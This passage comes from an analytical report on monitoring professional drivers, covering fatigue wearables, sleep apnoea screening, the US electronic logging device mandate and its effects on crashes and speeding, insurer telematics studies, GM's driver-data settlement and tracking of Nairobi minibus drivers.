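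The device misses 15 out of 16 events, so well-timed warnings are very unlikely to explain why harsh braking halved. The alerts may have reminded drivers to take sleep more seriously, or drivers may have braked more gently because they knew researchers were recording them. The trial was small and not randomised, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. If a reminder was enough, a carrier might get some of the same benefit without collecting drivers' heart-rate data.

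Employers also use wearables to encourage exercise and weight loss. *Keep on truckin'* (Virgara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of truck drivers in Australia are obese, compared with about a third of the population. It reviewed 19 studies with 2,137 participants. One British program gave drivers a Fitbit to count their steps, along with education and exercise equipment for the cab, while an American one ran a weight-loss competition between teams. In the combined results, the only significant improvement was a small-to-moderate rise in how much fruit and vegetables drivers ate. With so few trials, the review may have missed other benefits, but these programs are not yet a credible way to prevent crashes.

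### Whether drivers hide illness

American rules give sleepy drivers both a reason and an opportunity not to report their symptoms. The rules do not require screening for sleep apnoea and rely on drivers to report symptoms at their regular medical examination, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's statement *Crash risk soars among truck drivers who fail to adhere*. Federal regulators took a first step towards specific requirements in 2016 but withdrew the proposal the following year. A driver who leaves a carrier that knows about a sleep apnoea diagnosis can apply to another without disclosing it.

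Suppose a driver who reports symptoms will lose four weeks' pay, at $1,000 a week, while waiting for tests. If treatment lowered the risk of a serious preventable crash as much as the gap between Schneider's treated and untreated drivers, the yearly risk would fall from about 7% to 1.4%. Reporting would be worth the lost $4,000 only to a driver who put the personal cost of such a crash above about $71,000. Many drivers would value it that highly if they knew these odds, but the loss of pay is certain and immediate, and most drivers with apnoea do not know they have it. A driver who expects to lose the job permanently has even more reason to hide the symptoms.

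Direct evidence of concealment is scarce. At Schneider, 57.5% of the untreated drivers quit before the company could dismiss them, but Burks and colleagues did not follow them to their next jobs. Some drivers may also have deliberately left symptoms off the questionnaire. They would have been counted as low-risk controls and probably raised that group's crash rate, so the study could understate the danger of untreated apnoea.

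Drivers should be more willing to admit a problem if doing so does not cost them money. An airline's catering operation tests its truck drivers' alertness before each shift and moves tired ones to other work so that they still get paid, according to CCJ's *What's next in driver fatigue technology*. A representative said that fatigue alerts from the in-cab cameras then fell, though this is one employer's account. Schneider supplied machines to treat drivers' sleep apnoea, its health plan covered testing and treatment without a co-payment, and staff helped drivers get used to the machines. Even so, 22% of the drivers with apnoea never used theirs.

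Burks and colleagues want federal rules to require screening and treatment monitoring at every carrier, which would stop drivers from escaping a diagnosis by changing jobs. It would also make the first diagnosis more consequential, since a driver who could not tolerate the treatment would have no other carrier to go to. Most drivers could not easily fake an overnight sleep test, but they could much more easily give false answers on a questionnaire used to choose who takes it. A national program would therefore work better if it chose drivers for testing by things an examiner can measure, such as weight and blood pressure, and protected their pay while they waited for the result.

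## What compulsory electronic logs did to American trucking

Electronic logs count hours instead of measuring sleepiness, so they deal with fatigue more crudely than an eyelid camera or a sleep test. But the American mandate covered about 3 million drivers, which makes it the largest test of legally required driver monitoring. After it took effect, drivers broke the hours rules much less often. Crashes did not noticeably fall, and owner-operators with a single truck seem to have begun driving less safely.

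### What the regulator expected

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety first petitioned for automatic recorders more than 29 years before the final rule, according to its article *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). After a court struck down one rule and Congress ordered another, the FMCSA published the final rule in December 2015. Most drivers who kept paper logs had to switch to a device by 18 December 2017, although carriers with an older type of recorder could keep it for two more years. Enforcement was light until 1 April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device increased. Trucks from before model year 2000 were exempt, as were drivers who needed a log on no more than eight days in any 30.

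FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The agency valued this at $572 million a year, well below the expected cost of $1,836 million. Most of the expected benefit came from reduced paperwork, valued at $2,438 million. The forecast would therefore have shown a net gain of about $600 million even with no safety benefit.

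The FMCSA first compared hours-of-service violations per inspection before and after a group of carriers adopted the devices. It then used a statistical model of roadside inspections, with data on 9.7 million interventions from 2005 to 2007, to estimate how many crashes the drop in violations would prevent. OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, objected that the analysis ignored the extra pressure on drivers to speed. The FMCSA replied that its rules already prohibited carriers from scheduling trips that require speeding, but this does little to protect owner-operators who arrange their own trips.

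FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) compared trucks that already had electronic recorders with trucks that did not, using data from 11 carriers that covered 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile, and 5.1% fewer crashes that the driver could have prevented. A log should mainly affect preventable crashes, so the larger difference in total crashes suggests that the trucks with recorders also differed in other ways, such as their routes. The study had too few fatigue-related crashes, and too few crashes serious enough for federal records, to detect a difference in either. Most of the data came from large carriers, although the mandate mainly affected small ones.

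### Comparing small carriers with large ones

The best-known evaluation is *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* by Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), who used about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group, according to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works.

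Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much small carriers changed and subtracts the change among large carriers over the same period. For example, if a harsh winter raises crashes by 10% in both groups, the subtraction removes that increase. The method gives the effect of the mandate only if both groups would have changed by about the same amount without it.

MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* counts violations that were probably intentional, such as a false log, a missing log or driving past the daily limit. It reports that the most serious violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate and by more than half under strict enforcement. Among independent owner-operators, the share of inspections that found an intentional violation fell from 10.6% to 8.0% and then to 6.0%. At larger carriers, the share was already below 1%.

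The next table gives weekly averages from a 2019 version of *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, as reported in Overdrive's *Study*. "Before" means January to mid-December 2017, and "after" means April to August 2018.

| Trucks in the fleet | Crashes per week, before | Crashes per week, after | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
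| 1 (owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +3.9% | +35% |
| 2–6 | 242 | 247 | +2.1% | +17.5% |
| 7–20 | 254 | 261 | +2.8% | +11% |
| 21–100 | 373 | 369 | −1.1% | +14% |
| 101–1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3.5% | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −1.6% | +12% |

Unsafe-driving violations include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Comparing the same months of 2017 and 2018, which removes seasonal effects, gives larger increases for owner-operators, of 11.6% in crashes and about 43% in unsafe-driving violations. In the published paper, the estimated rise in unsafe-driving violations among single-truck carriers was 26%.

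The evidence of unsafe driving is much stronger for owner-operators than for other small carriers. Violations rose by 12% even in the largest fleets, where the mandate changed little, so something else must have been raising them too. They rose by no more than that among carriers with 7 to 20 trucks, even though most of these carriers were probably new to the devices. Only 15% of carriers with 5 to 99 trucks had started adopting the devices by September 2017, according to *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a summary of the research by the logistics company Spot.

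It is also hard to tell how far the mandate fell short of the forecast reduction in crashes. The forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes a year works out to about 35 a week, or 2% of the 1,717 weekly crashes before the mandate. During the winter of light enforcement, the weekly average rose to 1,912, so seasonal changes could easily hide a 2% improvement in the national total.

Comparing carriers by size is more informative. Even if every crash the mandate was forecast to prevent had been at a carrier with 100 trucks or fewer, crashes at those carriers should have fallen by only about 3.5%. In the table, they rose by 1.4%, while crashes at larger carriers fell by 2.8%. This is evidence against the forecast, but these small changes in raw counts do not show that the mandate caused more crashes.

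The researchers write that crashes at small firms "may have increased", but some accounts go further. University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports Balthrop's view that unsafe driving probably caused more crashes. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* cites an estimate from the paper's 2019 version that there were 2,290 to 3,266 extra crashes a year.

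### How a strict clock can make trucks faster

Scott and colleagues attribute the results to displacement, an idea they take from criminology. If police guard one street, some burglars move to the next. Similarly, a driver who can no longer hide extra hours may speed to make up the lost time, and the log is not required to record speeding.

Suppose a driver starts work at 6 a.m. and has to deliver a load 550 miles away that day. The 14-hour day ends at 8 p.m. Loading, refuelling, inspecting the truck and taking a break use three hours, which leaves 11 for driving, the legal maximum. The drive should take ten hours, two in towns at 35 mph and eight on the motorway at 60 mph, which leaves an hour to spare.

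If loading takes two hours longer than planned, the driver has only nine hours left for driving and must average 61 mph instead of 55 mph. Traffic in the towns won't move any faster, so the driver has to make up all the time on the motorway by averaging almost 69 mph for seven hours.

A driver who stays at 60 mph will be 60 miles short at 8 p.m. and must then rest for ten hours, so the load will arrive at 7 a.m. With a paper log, the driver could have delivered it at 9 p.m. by working an hour too long and hiding the extra time. The longer delay under an electronic log gives the driver a strong reason to hurry, even apart from the lost pay.

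FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a real trip with the same problem. Lisa and Lee Schmitt came on duty at 9 a.m. to collect a load of eggs in Minnesota, but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. They had until 11 p.m. to finish a six-hour drive to Iowa, and arrived with two and a half hours to spare. If they had still been half an hour away at 11 p.m., the compulsory rest would have made them late for their 9 a.m. delivery.

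Whether this exchange of tiredness for speed makes the roads more dangerous depends on how many crashes each causes. By the 2006 federal study's figures (13% of trucks for fatigue, 22.9% for driving too fast), a 28% rise in speed-related crashes would cancel the benefit of preventing half of the fatigue crashes. Land Line mentions much lower estimates of the share of crashes due to fatigue, from 1.4% to just under 4%. At 4%, a 9% rise in speed-related crashes would be enough. (Both calculations are generous to the logs, because halving the violations need not halve the number of tired drivers.)

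### Enforcement, freight and experience

Inspectors may have changed their behaviour along with drivers. In an OOIDA survey of 2,347 people, 39% said they had seen an officer skip another driver's logs because the truck had an electronic device. If officers trusted the devices and checked logs less closely, recorded violations would fall even if drivers worked as long as before. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the FMCSA's chief enforcement officer said in 2019 that violations for false logs had not fallen as much as hours violations overall, so some drivers were evidently still falsifying their logs.

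The regulator's own figures, which use a different count, also fell sharply, with the share of inspections finding an hours violation dropping from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. But a representative of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an inspectors' association, told Bus & Motorcoach News that the devices had also reduced mistakes in filling out the form, which have little to do with crashes. This affects Scott and colleagues' results less, because they counted intentional violations separately.

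Closer policing could also explain the rise in unsafe-driving violations, if officers stopped more small-carrier trucks to check for the new device. The researchers adjusted for the number of inspections at carriers of each size, but this only partly addresses the possibility, because officers may also have become stricter once they had stopped a truck. Policing would not explain the crash figures, since officers' interest in logs has little effect on whether a crash enters the federal records.

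Freight demand is a more serious problem, because freight was plentiful in 2018 and small carriers may have driven more miles. Overdrive points out that the 2019 version did not control for miles driven or for who was at fault in a crash. The researchers did use an index of national freight spending and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how far small carriers drove.

More driving probably can't explain the whole rise in unsafe-driving violations. If owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes only because they drove 11.6% more miles, their violations per mile would still have risen by about 28%. However, high freight prices could also have encouraged speeding. When prices rise, an owner-operator paid the market rate earns more from an extra trip, while an employee on a fixed rate per mile does not. Speeding might therefore have increased more at small carriers than at large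 ones in 2018 even without the mandate.

Changes in drivers' experience could also explain the extra crashes. A boom attracts new owner-operators, and the mandate may have persuaded some older ones to retire. Newer drivers crash more, so crashes could have risen even if no individual driver became less careful. The inspection and crash totals cannot separate changes in driving behavior from changes in the mix of drivers. If the mandate led experienced drivers to retire, it would still have caused the extra crashes, but not through displacement.

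The data include only five months of strict enforcement, which adds some uncertainty. The OOIDA Foundation notes in Land Line that states can also take months to report inspections and crashes. Late reports would make the last months look safer than they were, so they are unlikely to explain why crashes did not fall.

### Evidence on speeding and deaths

Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite trend in speeding. He compared the whole industry in the eight months before and after April 2018, and told CCJ, a trade magazine, that speeding violations had shown a "very dramatic decrease". He did not dispute the finding on crashes. He thought drivers slowed down because many carriers had bought broader telematics along with the logging device, which let the office see their speed.

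Bryan's account is plausible for fleets whose managers look at the data. It applies less well to owner-operators with no manager to do so, so drivers in some fleets could have slowed down while owner-operators sped up. That would fit displacement, in which drivers speed more where the device limits their hours and nobody checks their speed.

But this does not fully reconcile the two sets of data, because Scott and colleagues found more unsafe-driving violations in fleets of every size. Bryan had no control group, and CCJ gives no figures for the decrease. He also did his analysis in early 2019, soon after his second period ended, so late reports could have made the fall look larger than it was. Later federal data show no lasting improvement. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves.

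Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, also used a difference-in-differences method to study deaths before and after the mandate. He found no reduction, and concluded that the mandate may have raised the overall fatality rate. The lack of a reduction agrees with the crash results, but it is only weak evidence against the forecast of 26 fewer deaths. About 5,000 people a year die in American truck crashes, and chance alone can easily change that total by 70 or more, so even a very good study would struggle to detect a reduction of 26. The possible increase is more worrying, but that finding depends on whether the comparison group would otherwise have followed the same trend.

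National trends cannot replace such a comparison. FreightWaves reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% from 2016 to 2020, while Overdrive's *Truck-involved crash injuries, fatalities falling* (2025) describes a fall in deaths in 2023. The pandemic and changes in traffic levels and vehicle design also occurred during those years, so we cannot isolate the effect of the logs from either trend.

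The National Academies examined 1,365 large carriers from 2009 to 2022. Hours violations fell substantially, partly because of the mandate. For each type of crash, more than 70% of the variation in rates reflected lasting differences between carriers, so those with higher crash rates mostly continued to have them. The analysis was not designed to measure the mandate's effect on crashes, and it left out the small carriers that the mandate affected most.

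### Owner-operators who were exempt

*Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers* (Holzhacker, Loch and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed drivers who had to install a device with self-employed drivers who were exempt. The exempt drivers were a better control group than large carriers because a boom in demand should have affected two groups of self-employed drivers in the same freight market more equally.

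Major violations of the working-hours rules fell among the drivers who had to install a device, which makes it more likely that the mandate caused the fall that Scott and colleagues found. These drivers also worked less, left the industry more often and became more likely to subcontract for other companies. The main findings concern working hours and business decisions, so they do not show whether crashes changed.

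If the mandate led owner-operators to work less, their crashes should have fallen even if each mile was as dangerous as before. Any who became subcontractors would usually have operated under a larger company's registration, so their later crashes would count towards that company's total. Both changes should have lowered the number of crashes at single-truck carriers, yet it rose slightly. Either the driving became more dangerous or new owner-operators replaced those who left.

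Exempt drivers are not a perfect comparison either. The most obvious way for a long-haul owner-operator to be exempt is to drive a truck from before model year 2000, and people with these trucks may take shorter trips or be closer to retirement. Some may have kept or bought an old truck to avoid the device. In an Overdrive reader poll reported in *ELD mandate pre-2000 exemption* (Dills, 2016), 34% said they ran equipment from 1999 or earlier.

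If a similar share of all owner-operators was exempt, the small-carrier figures would understate the mandate's effect on the behaviour of those who had to comply. A 26% rise in unsafe-driving violations across the whole group would mean a rise of about 39% among drivers with new devices, assuming no change among exempt drivers. Researchers could test this by comparing unsafe-driving violations and crashes per mile between exempt and non-exempt owner-operators.

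## What insurers' monitoring changes and who pays for it

Car insurers can count crashes among hundreds of thousands of customers, which studies of truck fleets have rarely been able to do. In the largest study of insurers' monitoring, private motorists had about 30% fewer liability claims while a device tracked them than afterwards. But those motorists volunteered and kept the discount, whereas people who drive for a living usually have an employer who chooses the monitoring and holds the insurance policy.

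Monitoring can lower an insurer's costs by making customers drive more carefully, which prevents crashes. It can also lower them by attracting customers who were already careful, but this only moves safe drivers from one insurer to another and doesn't make the roads safer.

### What happened when the device came off

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer offered each new customer a small device to plug into the car for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when the driver did something that would worsen the score. Customers who joined got an immediate discount, then a lasting one that depended on their score and averaged about 7%. The insurer did not tell them exactly how it calculated the discount from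 their driving. Between 10% and 20% of customers completed the program, depending on the state and the year.

Comparing these customers with everyone else would mix the effect of monitoring on how people drive with differences in who chose to join. Jin and Vasserman could separate the two because monitoring ended after the first six months, so any difference that remained had to come from the kind of people who joined. Jin and Vasserman's published estimates imply the following numbers of liability claims per 1,000 drivers every six months, before any adjustment for age, car or driving record.

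| Customers | First six months | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Not monitored | 45 | 44 |
| Monitored in the first six months only | 32 | 39 |
| Gap | 13 | 5 |

The gap shrank from 13 claims to 5 once the devices came off. The remaining 5 are due to selection, since these drivers were safer than the others even when nobody was tracking them. The 8 that disappeared came from a temporary change in how they drove.

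After adjusting for drivers' characteristics, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the change in behaviour cut claims by 9 per 1,000, or 23%, which accounts for 64% of the gap. The average driver had the device for only 142 days of the six months, so they estimate that monitoring for the whole period would have cut claims by 29.5%.

This figure comes from comparing people's driving while monitored with their driving afterwards, because the insurer had no claims data on them from before they joined. If drivers became unusually careless when the device came off, 30% is too high. That seems unlikely, since such carelessness would probably wear off, and the gap between the two groups stayed about the same in later periods. The estimate would be too low if drivers kept some of their safer habits, but Jin and Vasserman found no clear sign of lasting learning.

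The study was not randomised, and the volunteers may have been people who found it easy to drive more carefully. Jin and Vasserman think the effect would probably be smaller among other motorists, and they cannot tell how much of it came from the prospect of a discount and how much from being observed. Still, they compared about 756,000 drivers and counted claims instead of hard brakes. Liability claims involve another party, so drivers cannot easily hide them. The study is stronger evidence that monitoring can prevent crashes than any of the fleet studies.

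The return to riskier driving contrasts with the NIOSH study, in which serious risky driving stayed low after coaching stopped. Coaching may teach habits that a temporary discount does not, but the NIOSH cameras also kept recording, so those drivers still had a reason to be careful. An employer who wanted the insurer's 30% improvement to last would probably have to keep monitoring.

The score also predicted later claims well. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. Even among drivers with similar characteristics, those whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims. The insurer therefore learned something from recorded driving that it did not learn from age, credit history and past accidents, which the argument for pricing insurance this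 way requires.

### Braking, mileage and money

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) used daily driving records to track how people's driving changed while the device was in the car. The data cover 135,540 people who asked a large American insurer for a quote between 2012 and 2014, of whom 40,527 chose monitoring. Monitored drivers' hard braking fell by an average of 21% over six months, but they drove as many miles as before.

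The raw averages fell further, from 5.5 hard brakes a day to fewer than 3. Part of that drop occurred because about 35% of drivers withdrew before the six months ended, and many of them often braked hard. The 21% estimate comes from a statistical model that follows individual drivers over time. Soleymanian and colleagues had no records from before the device was installed, so their estimate misses any improvement that began on the first day. They did not measure crashes, and some drivers may only have learned to avoid the beep.

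Money seems to have mattered as well as feedback. All the drivers got the same beeps and weekly emails, but they improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where premiums are usually higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. These states may also differ in other ways, such as traffic. The lasting discount averaged 12%, and the insurer never charged anyone extra for a bad score.

Before monitoring, the volunteers looked slightly riskier than the drivers who declined. They were 39 years old on average, compared with 49, and their initial premiums were a little higher. Safer drivers could still have been more likely to choose monitoring. Insurers charge young people more, so a careful 25-year-old has more to gain from being tracked than a careful 50-year-old with a clean record.

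### Who profits from a private score

An insurer that keeps its scores private knows which customers are cheap to insure, and its rivals do not. If a customer who pays $760 a year turns out to be 30% cheaper to insure than expected, rivals will still quote about $760, so the insurer can keep the customer by charging $720 and take most of the saving as profit. *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* (2018) notes that the customer would also have to go through monitoring again to earn a discount elsewhere.

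Even so, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program left customers $11.60 a year better off, averaged over all drivers in the market, including the large majority who never joined. The insurer earned $7.90 more per driver, while rivals lost $6.20 per driver because some of their safer customers left. The net gain was $13.30 per driver, and 64% of it came from safer driving. The estimate leaves out harm to crash victims that insurance does not cover, so it probably understates the value of the crashes avoided.

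It does allow for people's dislike of monitoring. According to NBER's research summary *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the average customer would have needed about $93 to accept monitoring, which may reflect a loss of privacy or the effort of driving carefully.

Jin and Vasserman also modelled a rule requiring the insurer to share its scores with rivals. They compared this rule with the prices the insurer actually charged and with the prices that would have earned the insurer the most.

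| | Actual prices, private data | Most profitable prices, private data | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's profit per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Customers' gain per driver per year, compared with actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing the data would leave customers worse off, because an insurer that cannot profit from the scores later has less reason to pay people to join. But this conclusion compares the last column with the middle one, which describes prices the insurer never charged. Compared with the prices it did charge, sharing would have made customers $2.20 a year better off. The model also assumes that rivals run no monitoring programs. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer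 keeps the data to itself for a short time and must then share it.

Competition may solve part of the problem without such a rule. In *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, Reimers and Shiller (2019) compared states where insurers introduced these programs at different times. The first insurers to offer monitoring earned higher profits at first, but lost them as others entered the market. Reimers and Shiller concluded that private driving data raised no new antitrust concerns.

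They also reported a "meaningful impact" on fatal crashes, which is harder to accept. Soleymanian and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 8.5% of American consumers had usage-based insurance, and Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate of less than 4% of the market. Even if 8.5% of drivers had 30% fewer fatal crashes, the total would fall by only about 2.6%, which would be hard to detect in state figures that vary from year to year. Jin and Vasserman add that Reimers and Shiller's data put the launch of the program they studied up to four years too early in some states.

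### When the employer holds the policy

Insurers used telematics in commercial fleets for several years before it became common in personal policies, according to ACT (2016), a technology group for insurance agents. But the best evidence comes from private motorists, who could refuse monitoring and mostly did. A carrier that installs cameras in every truck also monitors the drivers who would have refused. These drivers may respond less than volunteers, or resent monitoring more. They may also respond more, because with a bad record they could lose their job and not just a 12% discount.

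Employed drivers also stand to lose less money from a crash. Weisburd (2012), in *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts*, studied 1,045 employees of a large Israeli company who drove their own cars. The company gave free insurance to 755 higher-ranked employees, who paid about $120 after an accident and saw no rise in their premium. The other 290 bought their own insurance. They paid about $160 after an accident and faced a penalty of $80 to $400 when they renewed. The company assigned the free insurance by rank, so careless drivers could not choose the more generous policy.

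Weisburd's *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015) estimates that the company's policy reduced the driver's cost of an accident by an average of $235. Each $100 reduction raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10% of the 16.3% average. If the effect is proportional, the full $235 would add about 4 points. The 2012 draft put the effect at roughly twice that size, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

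Senior employees may have driven more, or driven home later and more tired. But Weisburd argues that they were probably safer drivers to begin with, since they tended to be older and better educated, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. The effect was stronger for minor accidents than for those likely to injure someone. This would make sense if money influences how carefully people park and fear of injury influences how they drive on a motorway. But people who face a penalty also have more reason to pay for a small dent themselves instead of reporting it, which would produce the same pattern.

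Schneider (2010), cited by Weisburd, compared New York taxi drivers who leased their cabs with those who owned them, and estimated that moral hazard raised the accident rate by 16%. Drivers choose whether to lease, so this estimate depends on how well Schneider accounted for other differences between the two groups.

If drivers take less care when someone else pays for the damage, there is more carelessness for monitoring to correct among employees than among private motorists. But employees get no discount for careful driving unless their employer passes it on. A carrier that pays $15,000 a year to insure each of 100 trucks and gets 3% off for sharing its data would save $45,000, or $450 per truck. If it passed on half of that, each driver would get $225 a year, more than twice the $93 that private motorists would have needed to accept six months with a plug-in device. A camera pointed at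 the driver's face all year is much more intrusive, so $225 might not be enough.

It is unclear how often carriers share such savings, which may be small, as with Sentry's discount. Instead of offering a discount, an insurer could refuse to cover a carrier without cameras, which would leave the carrier little choice and its drivers none. It is also unclear how many insurers do this. Owner-operators who buy their own insurance are much more like private motorists, because they can weigh the discount against their privacy.

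Employees also control less of what insurers measure than private motorists do. Mileage and hard braking together explained about 60% of the variation in the daily scores that Soleymanian and colleagues studied. Private motorists did not drive less to improve their scores, and a delivery driver could hardly drive less without losing work.

Monitoring data can also affect claims. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied did not use its data when handling claims, so a driver who had been speeding before a crash was no worse off in the claim for having the device. Commercial carriers often use footage in claims, so, unlike that insurer's volunteers, their drivers risk having it count against them.

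Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for employees' injuries at work, gives employers a further reason to monitor drivers' bodies. In the United States, employers pay the premiums, and larger employers' premiums usually rise after expensive claims. An insurer might therefore offer a discount to a carrier whose drivers wear devices that detect fatigue, though there is little evidence to support such a discount. The Malaysian wristband trial, for example, did not count injuries or claims. Drivers also have reason to worry that an insurer could use months of heart-rate data to argue that an injured driver was already ill or had started the shift without enough sleep.

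### Selling data collected for safety

General Motors (GM) ran a program called Smart Driver from 2016 to 2024 and told customers it would help them drive more safely. According to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026), state attorneys general accused the company of selling drivers' data to brokers, who resold it to insurers. The insurers allegedly used it to set prices and sometimes raise them. LexisNexis was among the brokers. The data covered nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

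GM allegedly promised not to give insurers the data without customers' consent. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that most people enrolled at the dealership while buying a car, and that many described pressure to sign. Dealership employees allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling customers, and GM ranked dealerships by how many they enrolled. Insurers could see how many trips drivers made, when each trip began and ended, how often they braked or accelerated sharply, and whether they broke the speed limit.

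The attorneys general also say that GM told more than 370,000 customers it was not monitoring them when it was. GM later removed these customers from the program without telling them, but allegedly let the brokers and insurers keep the data it had already sold.

In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, or about $21 for each driver whose data it sold. It must also collect less driving data and get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing it. GM had already agreed in May to pay California $12.75 million. In January 2025 it had promised the Federal Trade Commission not to give driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Texas sued GM separately in 2024, and Smalley reports that the case was still under way in October 2026.

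Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in January 2025, alleging that they paid app developers to include software that collected location and movement data from people's phones. If so, an insurer would not need a device in the car or a deal with the carmaker. Phone data can be misleading, because a phone moves in much the same way whether its owner is driving or sitting in the back of a taxi.

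These cases concern consumers, and it is unclear how many of them drove for a living or what they paid as a result. Ride-hailing and delivery drivers who use their own cars seem especially exposed. Forty short trips a day, many late at night, could make a driver look like a bad risk to a personal insurer. The same trips could also reveal that the car is being used for work, which many personal policies do not cover.

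The GM settlement would protect drivers less when their employers own the vehicles. It relies on the customer's consent, and the customer for a fleet of vans is the carrier that buys them, not the driver.

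## How monitoring affects drivers' effort, pay and control over their work

Monitoring can let employers demand more work from drivers and keep more of the money that work brings in. In a randomised experiment in Nairobi, minibus owners who received tracking data made higher profits, while their drivers worked longer days for about the same money. Nearly all the drivers who answered a later survey still said they preferred to drive with the tracker. Truck drivers in Liberia finished their trips much faster once managers could track them, but the best drivers became less satisfied and took worse care of their trucks.

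### What a Nairobi driver could keep

Most commuters in Nairobi travel in matatus, privately owned minibuses that usually have 14 seats. The owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target, typically about $30 after fuel. The driver hands over the target and shares any fares above it with a fare collector. If the day's fares fall short, the driver is supposed to hand over everything. The owner pays for repairs.

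The owner cannot see how many passengers got on, so drivers hold some money back on bad days. Suppose a driver has $28 left after fuel. The driver can claim to have only $21, hand that over and keep $7, and the owner cannot tell this from a day that really left $21. Economists call the $7 an information rent, income a worker can keep only because the employer lacks information. In *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2019) estimate that drivers without monitoring held back between $5.50 and $7.70 on low-earning days, depending on the definition of such a day.

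Drivers can also gain by leaving the licensed route without the owner knowing. A driver who avoids a traffic jam by taking a rough back road collects more fares, and the owner pays for the damaged shock absorbers.

Taking this money breaks the agreement, but it gives a poor driver some income on days when the contract promises none. Losing that income leaves the driver worse off, even if the owner has a right to the money.

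### What changed when owners saw the data

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, fitted trackers to 255 matatus on nine routes, each belonging to an owner who managed only that vehicle. The trackers recorded location, hours, distance and safety violations, but did not count passengers. For six months, a phone app showed the data to a randomly chosen half of the owners. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, so the experiment measured the effect of the owner seeing the data, not the effect of having a tracker in the vehicle.

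The main results of *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) hardly changed between the early drafts and the version in the *American Economic Review*. The published figures in the table come from *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024), a summary by UC Santa Cruz, Schönholzer's university.

| Effect of giving owners the data | Drafts of 2019 and 2021 | Published study |
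|---|---|---|
| Driver's daily target | −4.1% (not statistically significant) | About −5% |
| Repair costs | −46% | About −45% |
| Hours on the road | +9.9% | About +10% |
| Owner's profit | About +12% in months four and five | Almost +14% by month four |

Most of the extra profit came from owners' repair costs, which were about $2 a day lower by the sixth month. Monitored drivers stayed an average of 400 metres closer to their licensed routes. They also held back about $1 a day less on low-earning days, although their owners were no better than other owners at estimating how much the vehicle had earned. Drivers may have feared that an owner who knew the distance driven could work out the fares.

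By the sixth month, monitored drivers were on the road almost an hour and a half longer each day, in a job that already took about 14 hours a day. Their daily income rose by only about 1%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. These figures imply that hourly pay had fallen by about 8% by the end of the study, though the average fall over the whole study was smaller because hours rose gradually. Kelley, in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, reports that hourly pay stayed the same. Either way, drivers received little of the owners' gain.

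### Dividing the gain

Longer hours and stricter rules burden drivers in ways that financial accounts don't record. To estimate this burden, Kelley and her co-authors modeled the contract mathematically in a 2021 paper. They calculated that without monitoring, the job was worth $442 more to the driver than the next best work, with future days discounted. Monitoring reduced that value by $31, or 7%, and raised the contract's value to the owner by $41.

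The net gain of $10 has a standard error of about $23, so the true figure could easily be a loss. The estimate also depends on how much harder the job became, which the researchers could not measure. They instead chose the increase in drivers' burden that made their model reproduce the observed fall in the daily target, which was 22%, but that fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

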